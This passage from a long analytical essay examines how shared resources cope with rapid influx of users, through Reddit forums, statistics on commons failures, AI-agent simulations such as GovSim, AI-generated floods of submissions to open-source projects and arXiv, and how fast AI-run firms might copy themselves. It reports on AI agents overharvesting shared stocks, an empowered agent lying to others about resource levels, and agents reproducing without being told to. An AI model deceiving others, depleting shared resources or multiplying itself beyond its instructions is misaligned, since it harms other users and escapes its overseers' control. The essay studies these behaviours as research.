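The recovery in scores may not mean that quality recovered, because a popular comment can collect more votes when a forum has more readers, without being any better. Scores also rose steadily at a similar forum that Reddit had not promoted, and Lin and colleagues point out that new users may have outvoted unhappy old ones. The finding on topics is harder to explain away, because a forum swamped by people who ignored its purpose should have started to resemble the rest of the site.

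As the number of active users grew, their comments did become concentrated on a smaller share of the posts. Attention is the scarce resource here, so the surge strained the commons even though conversation remained civil.

### Why the forums had an easier task

Subscriber numbers overstate what the moderators faced. Most subscribers never write anything, and the number of people commenting each month often levelled off after an initial jump. In the year after the change, the number of commenters grew by only 8% at NoSleep and fell by 9% at a forum about books. It more than doubled in just three of the ten forums.

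The newcomers also arrived at a rate that did not depend on the forum's size. Lin and colleagues suggest a simple model in which c people join each month and a fraction p of the existing users leave:

users next month = (1 − p) × users this month + c

If c users join a forum each month and a fraction p of existing users leave, the number of users levels off at c/p. Suppose a forum starts with 20,000 active users, and each month 20,000 more join and a fifth of existing users leave. After the first month, newcomers make up 56% of the forum. After a year, the forum has about 94,500 users, close to its ceiling of 100,000, and that month's newcomers make up only 21%. If the number of users doubled every month instead, newcomers would make up at least half of the forum while the doubling continued. Even a large steady stream gets easier to absorb as the group absorbing it grows. Usenet shows that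 this does not guarantee success, but Usenet had no equivalent of Reddit's moderators, who have power over each forum.

Damage on a forum is also easy to undo, whereas the villagers of Kumaun could not put back an oak once it was cut. A moderator can delete a bad comment in a second and ban its author without needing a boat, a court or a vote. Software can do part of the work and can check ten thousand posts almost as easily as a hundred.

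Moderation still has limits. Chan, Lambert and colleagues' *Understanding Community Resilience*, which studied 6,306 posts that reached Reddit's front page, warns that sudden popularity can burden volunteers who are already overworked. The ten forums were probably stronger than average, since administrators are unlikely to have sent millions of people to a forum that was already failing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit passed over many good forums, and that small or specialised ones might react differently.

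In the forums, the Alpine communities and Maine's lobster fishery, somebody already had the power to refuse or remove users before the pressure peaked. The forums let almost everyone in and removed those who misbehaved, while the Alpine villages and the lobster fishers screened people before letting them in. The fishery now makes newcomers wait for a licence. Both methods worked, but removing people after they misbehave only works if the damage can be repaired.

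### How much the risk rises

Counts from Cox and colleagues give a rough estimate that 92% of cases without clear rules on who may use the resource failed, compared with 21% of cases with clear rules. These percentages can't be taken as the true risks, because researchers may have written up failures more or less often than they occur.

An odds ratio avoids part of this problem. The odds of failure, meaning failures divided by successes, were 8/31 (0.26) with clear rules and 22/2 (11) without them, or about 43 times as high. If researchers wrote up failures twice as often as successes, both odds would double and the ratio would stay the same. The estimate is very uncertain because the group without clear rules had only two successes, and the 95% range runs from about 8 to 220. The next table applies the ratio to three possible values for the true failure rate of commons with clear rules.

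| Failure rate with clear rules on membership | Implied failure rate without them | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 30% to 92% |
| 10% | 83% | 48% to 96% |
| 20% | 91% | 67% to 98% |

The true effect is probably smaller. The ratio is right only if researchers were equally likely to study failures with open borders and failures with closed ones, and open-border failures, such as outsiders stripping a reef, are more tempting to study. The ratio also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany boundaries, such as good monitoring. Even so, bias alone is unlikely to produce an effect this large. Cox and colleagues recommend a "probabilistic, rather than deterministic" reading of the principles, and two of their cases succeeded without clear membership.

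There is no such figure for speed. The case that speed matters rests on the models and a few timelines, above all Maine's. They suggest that the risk of collapse is higher when three conditions hold together: nobody can refuse new users or cap the total take, the resource recovers slowly or not at all, and users multiply several times over before a rule can take effect. Where one of these is missing, as in Orange County or on Reddit, people have coped with many new users. The human record does not show that rapid entry alone causes a commons with an enforced limit to collapse, partly because people have seldom entered one fast enough to test this.

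A direct study of the effect of speed could be done with about 160 commons, half growing slowly and half growing fast. If 20% of the slow-growing commons failed and 40% of the fast-growing ones did, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about twice as many cases as Cox and colleagues could find for any purpose, and would have to count the users of each commons every year.

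## What AI agents have done so far in simulated and real commons

Simulations are much cheaper than field studies, and they let a researcher run the same commons many times, changing one thing at a time. Since 2024, several groups have simulated commons whose users are AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that read a description of their situation and reply with a decision. These experiments show how AI agents treat a commons under pressure, but almost all of them keep the number of users fixed during a run.

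### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which several later simulations build on. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then learn what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. A run lasts 12 months. The agents can catch 10 tons each every month without depleting the lake, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100.

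Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake within the first month or two. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. It succeeded in all five runs with the lake, but in only one of five with a shared pasture and two of five with a river polluted by factories. The three versions have the same arithmetic, so the difference must come from how each situation was described.

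Discussion helped, and so did reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. When Piatti and colleagues added this reminder, the average run lasted four months longer. Many of the early failures therefore seem to have happened because the agents did not work out the consequences of taking too much, and newer models may be better at working them out.

### One greedy newcomer

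GovSim also tested the effect of a newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a cooperative routine before a fifth joined. The fifth agent's instructions were to make money, break rules if that helped, and not care whether any fish were left.

| Version | Runs that lasted a year, without newcomer | Runs that lasted a year, with newcomer | Average survival, without and with newcomer |
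|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12 and 12 months |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.6 and 4.4 months |
| River | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 9.2 and 3.4 months |
| All | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 9.3 and 6.6 months |

In one lake run that Piatti and colleagues describe in detail, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month. The others could not fine or expel it, so they could only try to persuade it. They brought up the catch in discussion, and it took less from then on.

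The overall fall is weak evidence that newcomers are dangerous. If the newcomer made no difference, a gap of three runs in 15 would still arise by chance almost half the time. The river result is also hard to interpret. The newcomer first harvested in month 4, but the average run lasted only 3.4 months, so at least one river must have collapsed before the newcomer used it. The residents also differed from the agents in the ordinary runs, because only the residents were instructed to care about their village.

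The test also involved no crowding, since the lake can support five agents at 10 tons each and the newcomer was the fifth. The change was in the newcomer's attitude, as in the experiments with human newcomers who had to learn a group's norms.

Another experiment suggests that the number of uncooperative agents matters. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents built on different models could contribute to a shared fund. Qwen, a model that contributed nothing when it played only with copies of itself, cooperated fully in a group with four cooperative models and an elected manager. In groups without a manager that included both Qwen and Grok, another uncooperative model, the two drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20. This resembles the village model in which enforcers can reform a few newcomers but not many at once. However, the groups with more defectors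 also lacked a manager, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

### Crowding without greed

A newcomer who follows the rules could do more damage than the greedy newcomer in GovSim. Suppose five agents have agreed to catch 10 tons each per month, and a sixth joins and also takes 10. They catch 60 of the lake's 100 tons, and the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. The next month they catch 60 again, leaving 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the rule allows them 60 tons, but the lake has only 40. If they had split the sustainable catch of 50 tons six ways as soon as the newcomer arrived, the lake would have refilled every month.

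*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar pressure by shrinking the resource instead of adding users. In the experiment, four copies of one model shared an energy reserve that renewed itself fastest when half full. Each copy needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from the reserve to keep its own electricity supply going, so the four together needed 11 kWh a night. The copies could see the state of the reserve but could not communicate or see what the others had taken. The models tested were small ones from OpenAI and Google, along with xAI's Grok-4.3, and each was run ten times at each setting.

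| Fastest possible renewal, per round | Demand divided by renewal | Average shortfall below the half-full level |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | None |
| 11 kWh | 1.0 | 0 to 0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 1.1 | 13 to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 39 to 58% |

At the last setting, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The first empty night came after an average of 14 to 20 rounds, depending on the model, so the agents had time to see the decline. They could contribute more by day or switch off some of their flexible demand at night, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a common policy could have kept the reserve healthy under the same conditions.

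The same arithmetic applies to new users. If a reserve renews just fast enough for four users, a fifth raises the ratio to 1.25, beyond the worst setting in the experiment. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, Google's model did much better, but the other two did not. These agents could not make agreements, so the experiment shows how they behave under something like open access and provides little evidence about whether they could govern themselves.

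### Laws for a shrinking lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents make their own laws. Five agents shared a lake like GovSim's, and each needed 7 tons of fish a round. An agent that fell short had to draw on its savings, and it dropped out for good once they ran out. In each round the agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker ran each proposal on a copy of the lake, and then the agents voted. Any law that won a majority took effect immediately and stayed in force. The agents could therefore make a rule in a single round, while Alanya's fishers had needed more than a decade.

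Eight models played five runs under each condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent dropped out because of poverty.

| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch (the agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, but that result is uncertain. It would arise by chance 3.5% of the time if it were the only comparison, and about 21% of the time after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made. When the lake shrank, laws made almost no difference. In the worst case, the sustainable catch per agent fell from 10 tons to 5.6, as it would if the number of users on a full lake rose from five to about nine.

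The agents did propose solutions. Nearly 17% of their proposals would have expelled an agent named in the checker's preview, but only 1.6% of these passed. Catch limits made up 47% of proposals, and 35% of those passed. Rehm then replayed votes on one expulsion law with different wording and timing. The law won 8% of votes when it would expel an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, and 55% when the expulsion would happen in a later crisis and the preview named nobody.

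This is a reason to set limits on membership before a commons is crowded. A community may accept a rule for removing surplus users while nobody knows whom it will remove, and refuse the same rule later. The timing of expulsions also supports acting early. All seven runs with an expulsion in the first few rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six in which the first expulsion came in round 6 or later. But there were very few runs, and groups that can agree early may be more likely to succeed anyway.

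In the worst case, success also rose to 27.5% when either the models could reason at length or the community started with a treasury of 100 units. With the treasury, the agents passed laws to share out the savings and rarely tried to expel anyone. All five members survived in 10 of 40 runs. When a single agent could pass laws alone, success was lower, at 15%, although every expulsion it wanted took effect.

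Agents could leave this lake, but no new ones could join. If four newcomers had caused the shortage, they would presumably have had votes too, and a law to exclude them would have needed votes from all five original agents or from some of the newcomers.

### Larger groups and identical copies

Most of these experiments involve four or five agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached 256 by having models write strategies in advance. Three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described strategies in words and then turned them into code, which played the game without further help. Half the strategies came from prompts that favoured the group, and half from prompts that favoured the individual.

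In one commons game, each player takes either half or all of an equal share of the stock. The stock grows back completely if everybody takes half, but nothing is left if everybody takes a full share. Taking a full share doubles a player's income for that round in a group of any size, but does less damage to the stock in a larger group. The rules imply that one such player among four reduces the next round's stock by 16%, while one among 64 reduces it by less than 1%. Hardin's herder had a similar incentive, because he kept all the gain from adding an animal but shared the damage from overgrazing with the other herders.

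Large groups could succeed when every strategy favoured the group. Strategies from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models then did well at all group sizes, while Google's reached only half the possible benefit in groups of 64. Large groups did badly when Willis and colleagues simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant and tended to copy whoever earned more. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 100 for the best, the outcome settled at 91 in groups of four and 15 in groups of 64. Only 19% of the assistants in the larger groups still had instructions that favoured the group.

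Copies of one model tend to choose the same target at the same moment because they reason alike. If they collide, they all change their minds in the same way and collide again. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this the symmetry trap in *Theory of Scene*. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the agents' answers, two identical agents never finished a task that required them to pick different objects without communicating. Random choice is not a good remedy, because if ten boats pick among ten fishing sites at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is about 1 in 2,800.

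The remedy in *Theory of Scene* works rather like Alanya's lottery. Each agent has a public label and follows a reasoning procedure that leads all of them to the same division of the work, in which the label determines each agent's part. In GovSim this nearly doubled the total catch compared with agents that tried to predict one another. Yuan and colleagues then raised the number of agents from 5 to as many as 100 while keeping the lake at 100 tons. Their method held up with as many as 20 agents in the lake and pasture versions, and all the other methods had nearly collapsed by 50. GovSim counts in whole tons, so with more than 50 agents an equal share of the sustainable catch is less than one ton, and some agents must take nothing each month to keep the catch sustainable. The agents would need a rotation, which is harder to agree on than a quota.

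Growth also weakens reputation. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studied groups in which anyone treated badly told four others. In a simulation with simple rule-following agents, the share of decisions made by someone who had heard the relevant gossip fell from 75% in a small group to 1.3% in a group a hundred times larger. With language-model agents, gossip led to ten punishments in a group of eight. In a group of 64, it reached none of the 945 decisions it could have informed.

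Gossip stopped working at a population proportional to the number of people each victim told multiplied by how long they remembered, so doubling either one only doubles that limit. A public record worked much better. About 93% of decision-makers had the relevant information even as the population grew, with no change in how the agents responded to it. However, a record works only if users cannot change their names.

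### Powerful users and human ones

The simulations described so far give all users the same power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) made one of four agents stronger. In every version, the resource doubled each round up to a maximum, and the agents earned money from what they took and from an equal share of what was left. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same limit on how much it could take. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained. In the final version, the king could also lie to the others about how much of the resource there was.

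| Version | Average share of runs that lasted 12 rounds, across six models |
|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 90% |
| Boss | 47% |
| King | 23% |
| King who can lie | 13% |

The averages combine very different results. GPT-4o sustained the resource in every run with an honest king, while the newer GPT-5 succeeded in every run with a boss and in none with a king. The stronger model was therefore not always safer. The experiment is relevant to entry because a single user with enough capacity can deplete a shared resource just as a crowd can. The rules would also have let GovSim's newcomer ask for all the fish in the lake.

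People did better than AI agents in one direct comparison, though the AI is now old. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents picking apples in the same computer game. Apples grew back on a tree until somebody took its last one, and then the tree disappeared. Every game included a program that always overharvested, and the researchers also removed apples at random to see how the groups recovered.

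The human groups left more apples and trees, and stayed steady as the shocks grew worse. They did almost as well without talking. The AI groups deteriorated quickly unless they could communicate, and even then did not do as well as the human groups. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the people left the last apple on each tree while the agents tended to take it. The overharvesting program was there from the start, so the experiment tests how groups cope with an existing overharvester, not how they respond to a newcomer.

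### What nobody has varied

None of these experiments compares fast entry with slow entry.

| Simulation | Number of users | What the researchers changed | Did users join during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | 4, then 5 | One greedy newcomer | Once |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Fixed | Human or AI players, communication, shocks | No |
| Borah | 4 | Power of one user | No |
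| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | 4 | Speed of renewal | No |
| Rehm | 5 | Capacity, power to make laws | No, but users could be expelled |
| Willis and colleagues | 4 to 256 | Group size, attitude | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | 5 to 100 | Number of users, reasoning method | No |

Two simulations come closer because their users multiply. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), AI agents that could reproduce did so without being told to, and their number grew exponentially over 200 steps. But food was plentiful and few agents died, so they had little need to govern its use. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), simple agents without language models multiplied until they filled their space, and when they shared one global resource, every run ended in collapse. Neither result shows what slower growth would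 have changed.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. It could start with five agents and a working agreement, then add newcomers at different speeds until every run had the same number of agents. Half the groups could be allowed to refuse newcomers. Piatti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a simulated year on the lake with GPT-4o cost about $5, so 160 runs, one for each commons that a field study would need, would have cost about $800, or somewhat more with larger groups. The experiment should include stronger models, since most of the later experiments used small or older ones.

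### The time of open-source reviewers

AI output has also begun to crowd some real commons, including open-source software, which is code that anyone may use and offer to improve. The maintainers who run a project are often volunteers, and they have to check every proposed change before accepting it. As on a forum, every careless submission uses up some of their limited time. AI has made submissions much easier to write, but checking them still takes care.

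Suppose maintainers can check 30 submissions a week and receive exactly 30, half of them good, so they accept 15. If AI users then send another 30, of which three are good, the maintainers can read only half of the submissions. If they choose at random, they will find about nine good ones, even though 18 arrived. An honest newcomer's chance of being read also falls by half.

Maintainers have described this kind of strain. In February 2026 Rémi Verschelde, who works on the game engine Godot, called AI-written submissions "increasingly draining and demoralizing" in a post cited by *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that duplicate AI-generated reports had made the system's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to a news story cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026).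 The duplicates look like the symmetry trap occurring outside the laboratory. People who use similar AI tools on the same code will tend to find the same flaws, and on a private list they cannot see whether others have already reported them.

Machines can also overload a project without submitting anything. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that went down because AI companies' programs competed to download their contents as training data.

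### How the projects closed their boundaries

GitHub, the website where much open-source work happens, compared the flood to Usenet's Eternal September in a 2026 post about its plans to help maintainers. It has also given projects new ways to limit who may submit changes. Individual projects have tried several other defences, and each burdens honest people in a different way.

| Response | How it protects reviewers | Likely cost to honest newcomers |
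|---|---|---|
| Limit who may submit | Keeps strangers out | They cannot build a record by contributing |
| Stop paying for reports of security flaws | Removes the profit from mass submissions | They lose a source of income |
| Restrict or ban AI-written code | Gives maintainers a reason to reject it quickly | They may face suspicion, or lose a tool they use well |
| Move reports from a private list to a public system | Lets people see what others have reported | Few, though attackers may learn of flaws sooner |
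| Use an AI reviewer | Adds capacity | They may have more machine-written submissions to compete with |

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, chose the second of these. They ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws, after AI-written reports overwhelmed it, according to a 2026 report cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. The entry model explains why this might work. If a report costs $1 to generate and a valid one earns $500, sending reports is profitable even when 99.7% of them are worthless. Without a bounty, the remaining rewards are reputation and a safer program, which matter more to people who intend to stay.

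Rules on AI-written code spread quickly. According to the sources listed in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), by late March 2026 Kornia, a computer vision library, had a written AI policy, and opponents of AI-written code had started a petition to keep it out of the core of Node.js, a widely used platform for running web software. Ghostty, a terminal program, had a policy by May. The rule lag was probably months, but it cannot be calculated because it is unclear when each project first ran into trouble.

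The maintainers had a large advantage over most of the fishers in earlier sections because nobody could add code without their approval. They could therefore introduce a new rule with little more than a text file or a changed setting. But they still had to read a submission before refusing it. A bad Reddit comment usually takes seconds to judge, while a plausible piece of code can take an hour, so screening people before they submit saves more time on a software project than on a forum.

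### When reviewers use AI too

There is little evidence on whether these defences work, and the best of it concerns AI reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studies GitHub's Copilot reviewer, which became available in 2025. The paper compares changes in projects that adopted the reviewer with changes over the same period in projects that did not.

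Submissions and maintainers' workload both rose sharply after a project adopted the review tool. Over time people contributed less, but programs kept submitting at the higher rate. Reviews of human submissions became faster, while submissions written by programs took longer to review and accept. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool made reviewing more efficient but increased the total burden.

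The entry model would predict this result. Faster feedback makes submitting more rewarding, so more users arrive until the extra capacity is full again. Green Bay's aquifer followed the same pattern when demand grew after the first pipeline. The comparison with other projects makes it less likely that a general rise in AI use explains the result, although projects that expected more submissions may have been keener to adopt a reviewer. The decline in human contributions is more worrying, because a project needs some of its newcomers to become maintainers.

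### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before journals publish them, also depends on people who check submissions. Its monthly total roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and reported that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

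Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152 (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with the monthly growth of about 3% that would double submissions in two years. The limit did not visibly slow growth, but one month is too short to judge its effect, and submissions might have risen faster without it.

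The limit probably does little harm to honest newcomers, because few people have three papers ready in their first month. It mainly hinders productive researchers and groups that leave all their uploading to one member, but it also stops a single account from flooding the moderators with papers.

The limit of two papers a month applies to each person, so it does not cap the total. Ten colleagues may submit 20 papers a month between them, and a hundred may submit 200. October's papers needed at least 21,076 submitters, and each additional submitter may send two more a month. The limit can therefore keep the moderators' workload steady only if something else controls how many people, or programs using people's names, can register.

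## How fast firms could copy themselves

The number of programs sending papers to arXiv could rise quickly if AI firms can duplicate themselves. It is hard to say how quickly, because "machine speed" covers three processes that take different amounts of time. Copying a firm's software can take minutes, adding computers to run the copies takes months, and adding mines, power plants and pumps usually takes years.

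Only mines, industrial plants and pumps draw directly on a physical commons such as an aquifer, although data centres already use a lot of electricity, as well as water for cooling. If its owner already has the computers, copied software can crowd a commons of human attention, such as open-source reviewers' time, without any new equipment.

### The idea of a copied firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company whose workers and managers are all AI. He argues that human companies grow slowly because they have to find and train good people. If an excellent engineer were software, a company could copy that engineer with all their skill and judgment. It could also copy a manager, or a team that works well together.

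Patel extends this to whole firms by quoting the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best companies don't clone themselves until only their descendants are left. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who cannot be copied. Fast-food chains come fairly close to cloning themselves, but each new restaurant still has to hire and train its staff.

The economist Robin Hanson had already written about copied workers that were software emulations of particular human brains. Patel instead considers descendants of today's language models. In both versions, skilled workers stop being scarce, and the limit becomes the computing power to run them.

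Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work. The essay also leaves open whether copying would produce many firms or a few enormous ones. Copies could coordinate so easily that one company might absorb most of the others, but a company that large could lose touch with what customers want. Patel also expects know-how to become a firm's most valuable asset. The firm's owner would have good reason to stop anyone else from copying that know-how, so the new users of a commons might be a thousand copies with the same owner.

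### Copying the software

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, has a trillion weights. They take up 500 gigabytes in the compressed form used in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move that file in under seven minutes. A firm would also have to copy its records and instructions, but the whole job would probably take hours at most.

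One set of weights can serve many agents at once, so often nobody needs to move the file. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 chips could handle about 870 fairly short requests at a time before adding more brought no further gain. When each request came with about three times as much text to read, which is closer to how agents work, the number fell to about 130. Starting another agent therefore takes seconds until the rack is full, after which each new agent slows the others down or needs another rack.

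A company that already owns the computers can assemble a large workforce quickly. *Live Science* reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. If all of them worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 people work in a year.

But the copies would soon run out of hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. With today's best models, those chips could run enough agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, that is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. Suppose a firm needs 100 agents and starts with ten copies of itself. If the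 number of copies doubled every week, they would fill that hardware in 15 to 17 weeks. After that, they could multiply only as fast as somebody added computers.

### Adding computing power

The best current measure of that limit is the world's capacity to run AI agents, which Li estimated from chip sales and chip performance in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Something that grows by a factor of F each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln F months. At 4.6× a year, capacity doubles about every 5.5 months, so three doublings take about 16 months.

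Raw computing power grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6, or a doubling every 8.7 months. Agent capacity grew faster largely because newer chips are better at running agents. Epoch AI expects this pace to slow. It found that growth in quarterly sales of new computing power has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Several shortages hold growth back:

- **Memory.** The supply of fast memory and of advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Li and Bye expect memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027.
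- **Power.** AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State (see Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Three doublings at today's efficiency would need as much electricity as eight such states.
- **Price.** In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year at constant prices, while the capacity to supply it grew 3.4-fold. Both figures are uncertain, but a gap like that would push prices up.

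A high price for computing discourages barely profitable copies, but it does not favor copies that treat a commons well. The most profitable copies survive, and a firm can raise its profits by taking a resource that nobody charges for. Li and Bye also consider the opposite outcome, in which companies build more computing capacity than customers want. Owners of idle computers might then try almost any use that earned more than the cost of electricity.

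World capacity also doesn't limit how fast agents can enter a particular commons, because they can take computing power away from other uses. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, describes this kind of growth among OpenAI's own researchers, whose use of agents (valued at the prices customers pay) has been doubling more than five times as fast as world capacity. Suppose agents of one kind begin with a thousandth of world capacity and double monthly. Even with world capacity growing, they would use all of it in about a year, but by then they would have multiplied more than 4,000-fold, which few commons could withstand.

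### How much of a firm AI can run

A firm that can copy itself also has to work without people, and AI cannot yet run a firm that way. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

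That is a very fast improvement, but a firm has to do many jobs in a row. If it had to complete three such projects without help, and the outcomes were independent, it would succeed about 7% of the time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test in which the models did worse. None of the six models tried in November 2026 completed any task taken from Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of its employees.

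However, even incompetent copies can overload a commons, as the floods of worthless AI-written bug reports showed. An unreliable firm would have more trouble copying itself into mining or fishing, where it could lose a machine or a boat with each failure.

### Adding mines, plants and pumps

Physical equipment multiplies much more slowly at present. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time for robot production at about three years. New factories take time to build, and a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, would limit humanoid robot production to around 500,000 a year, still about 30 times current output.

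Firms could copy themselves much faster if robots made robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Today a new factory needs workers to run it. If machines could do that work, factories could produce both more factories and the robots to staff them. A $30,000 robot that did $30 worth of work an hour, around the clock, would produce about $260,000 worth of labour a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

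Binder calculates the pace from US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. They show how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to make more steel, machinery and electricity. If industry reinvests everything it makes, its stock of equipment grows at a steady rate g and doubles every ln 2 / g years. The more technical account in Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* puts g at 0.788 a year with factories running at emergency levels, a doubling time of 10.6 months. Construction delays lengthen this, though Binder still expects a doubling time of less than two years. If people consume half of the output, the doubling time is about 20 months.

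This pace applies to an economy that has already shifted to heavy industry, and that shift would take years. Even with AI that could do all human work, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again.

In *The industrial explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) similarly estimate that robot factories could replicate about once a year. In an earlier stage they describe, AI directs human workers. Individual workers might become twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, while the number of manual workers doubles. Davidson and Hadshar round the combined effect to a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years, though they are uncertain about all three numbers. That is more than three doublings, so AI could greatly increase the pressure on a physical commons before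 any robot copied itself.

The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, wrote that Binder shows such rapid growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder thinks current systems are not close to doing everything people do. Trammell and Korinek also find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could replicate themselves, but their result, like Binder's, depends on full automation and does not make that assumption more likely to hold.

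One reader of Binder's series argued that the most advanced chip factories might be too complex and slow to build for their output to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could afford to expand chip production well in advance. They disagree about whether money can make up for long lead times. The current shortage of memory chips suggests that it can't do so quickly, although that shortage arose in an economy that still depends on human labour.

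Binder also finds that running out of minerals would barely slow growth. Moving to poorer ores would lower g by only about 0.02, because mining is around 1% of economic output. Oil is the main exception, since building enough equipment for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the remaining reserves. That expansion would take about two years at Binder's fastest pace. Such a small effect on growth is worrying for a commons, since few users would stop as costs rose. The tables record purchases, so they leave out groundwater or clean air that a factory takes for free.

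### How these speeds compare with human rushes

In the doubling race described earlier, newcomers filled the commons in three doublings. The next table applies that test to each pace. The last column uses a five-year delay, about the time from when urchin buyers arrived in Maine to the state's first permit.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Three doublings | Growth in five years at that pace |
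|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents | About 1 month | 3 months | Would soon exceed world capacity |
| World capacity to run agents | 5.5 months | 16 months | About 2,000-fold |
| World computing power | 8.7 months | 26 months | About 120-fold |
| Automated industry, reinvesting everything | About 1 year | 3 years | 32-fold |
| Automated industry, reinvesting half | 20 months | 5 years | 8-fold |
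| Robot production today | About 3 years | 9 years | About 3-fold |

The long-run figures are extrapolations, and the 2,000-fold growth in agent capacity is particularly unlikely because Epoch AI expects a slowdown. The three-doubling column depends less on assumptions about the distant future.

Human users have already entered some physical commons about as fast as automated industry would grow, as in Maine's urchin boom and (if the official's estimate is right) at Celestún. Those rushes were possible because people and boats moved in from other work, and they ended when the local resource or the supply of newcomers ran out. Automated industry would be unusual because its total equipment would keep doubling, which could put many commons under pressure at once. Robots could also move between places, so entry into a single fishery or aquifer could be faster than the table suggests.

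Copied firms could also hire existing equipment, for example by bidding for the boats in a harbour and running them day and night. The stock of boats would then limit the catch, but a fleet that had been idle for half the year could double its fishing effort without new boats.

### Legal limits on entry

Having to register a company does little to slow copying. In many countries anyone can do it online within days, and an existing company can usually run more agents without registering anything. Some laws require a human to take part. Every British company, for example, must have at least one human director, but the same person may direct many companies. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the future, describes human boards partly managing the first companies without human workers. If a person had to carefully read and approve each copy's important decisions, the time people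 had for reading would limit how fast firms could copy themselves.

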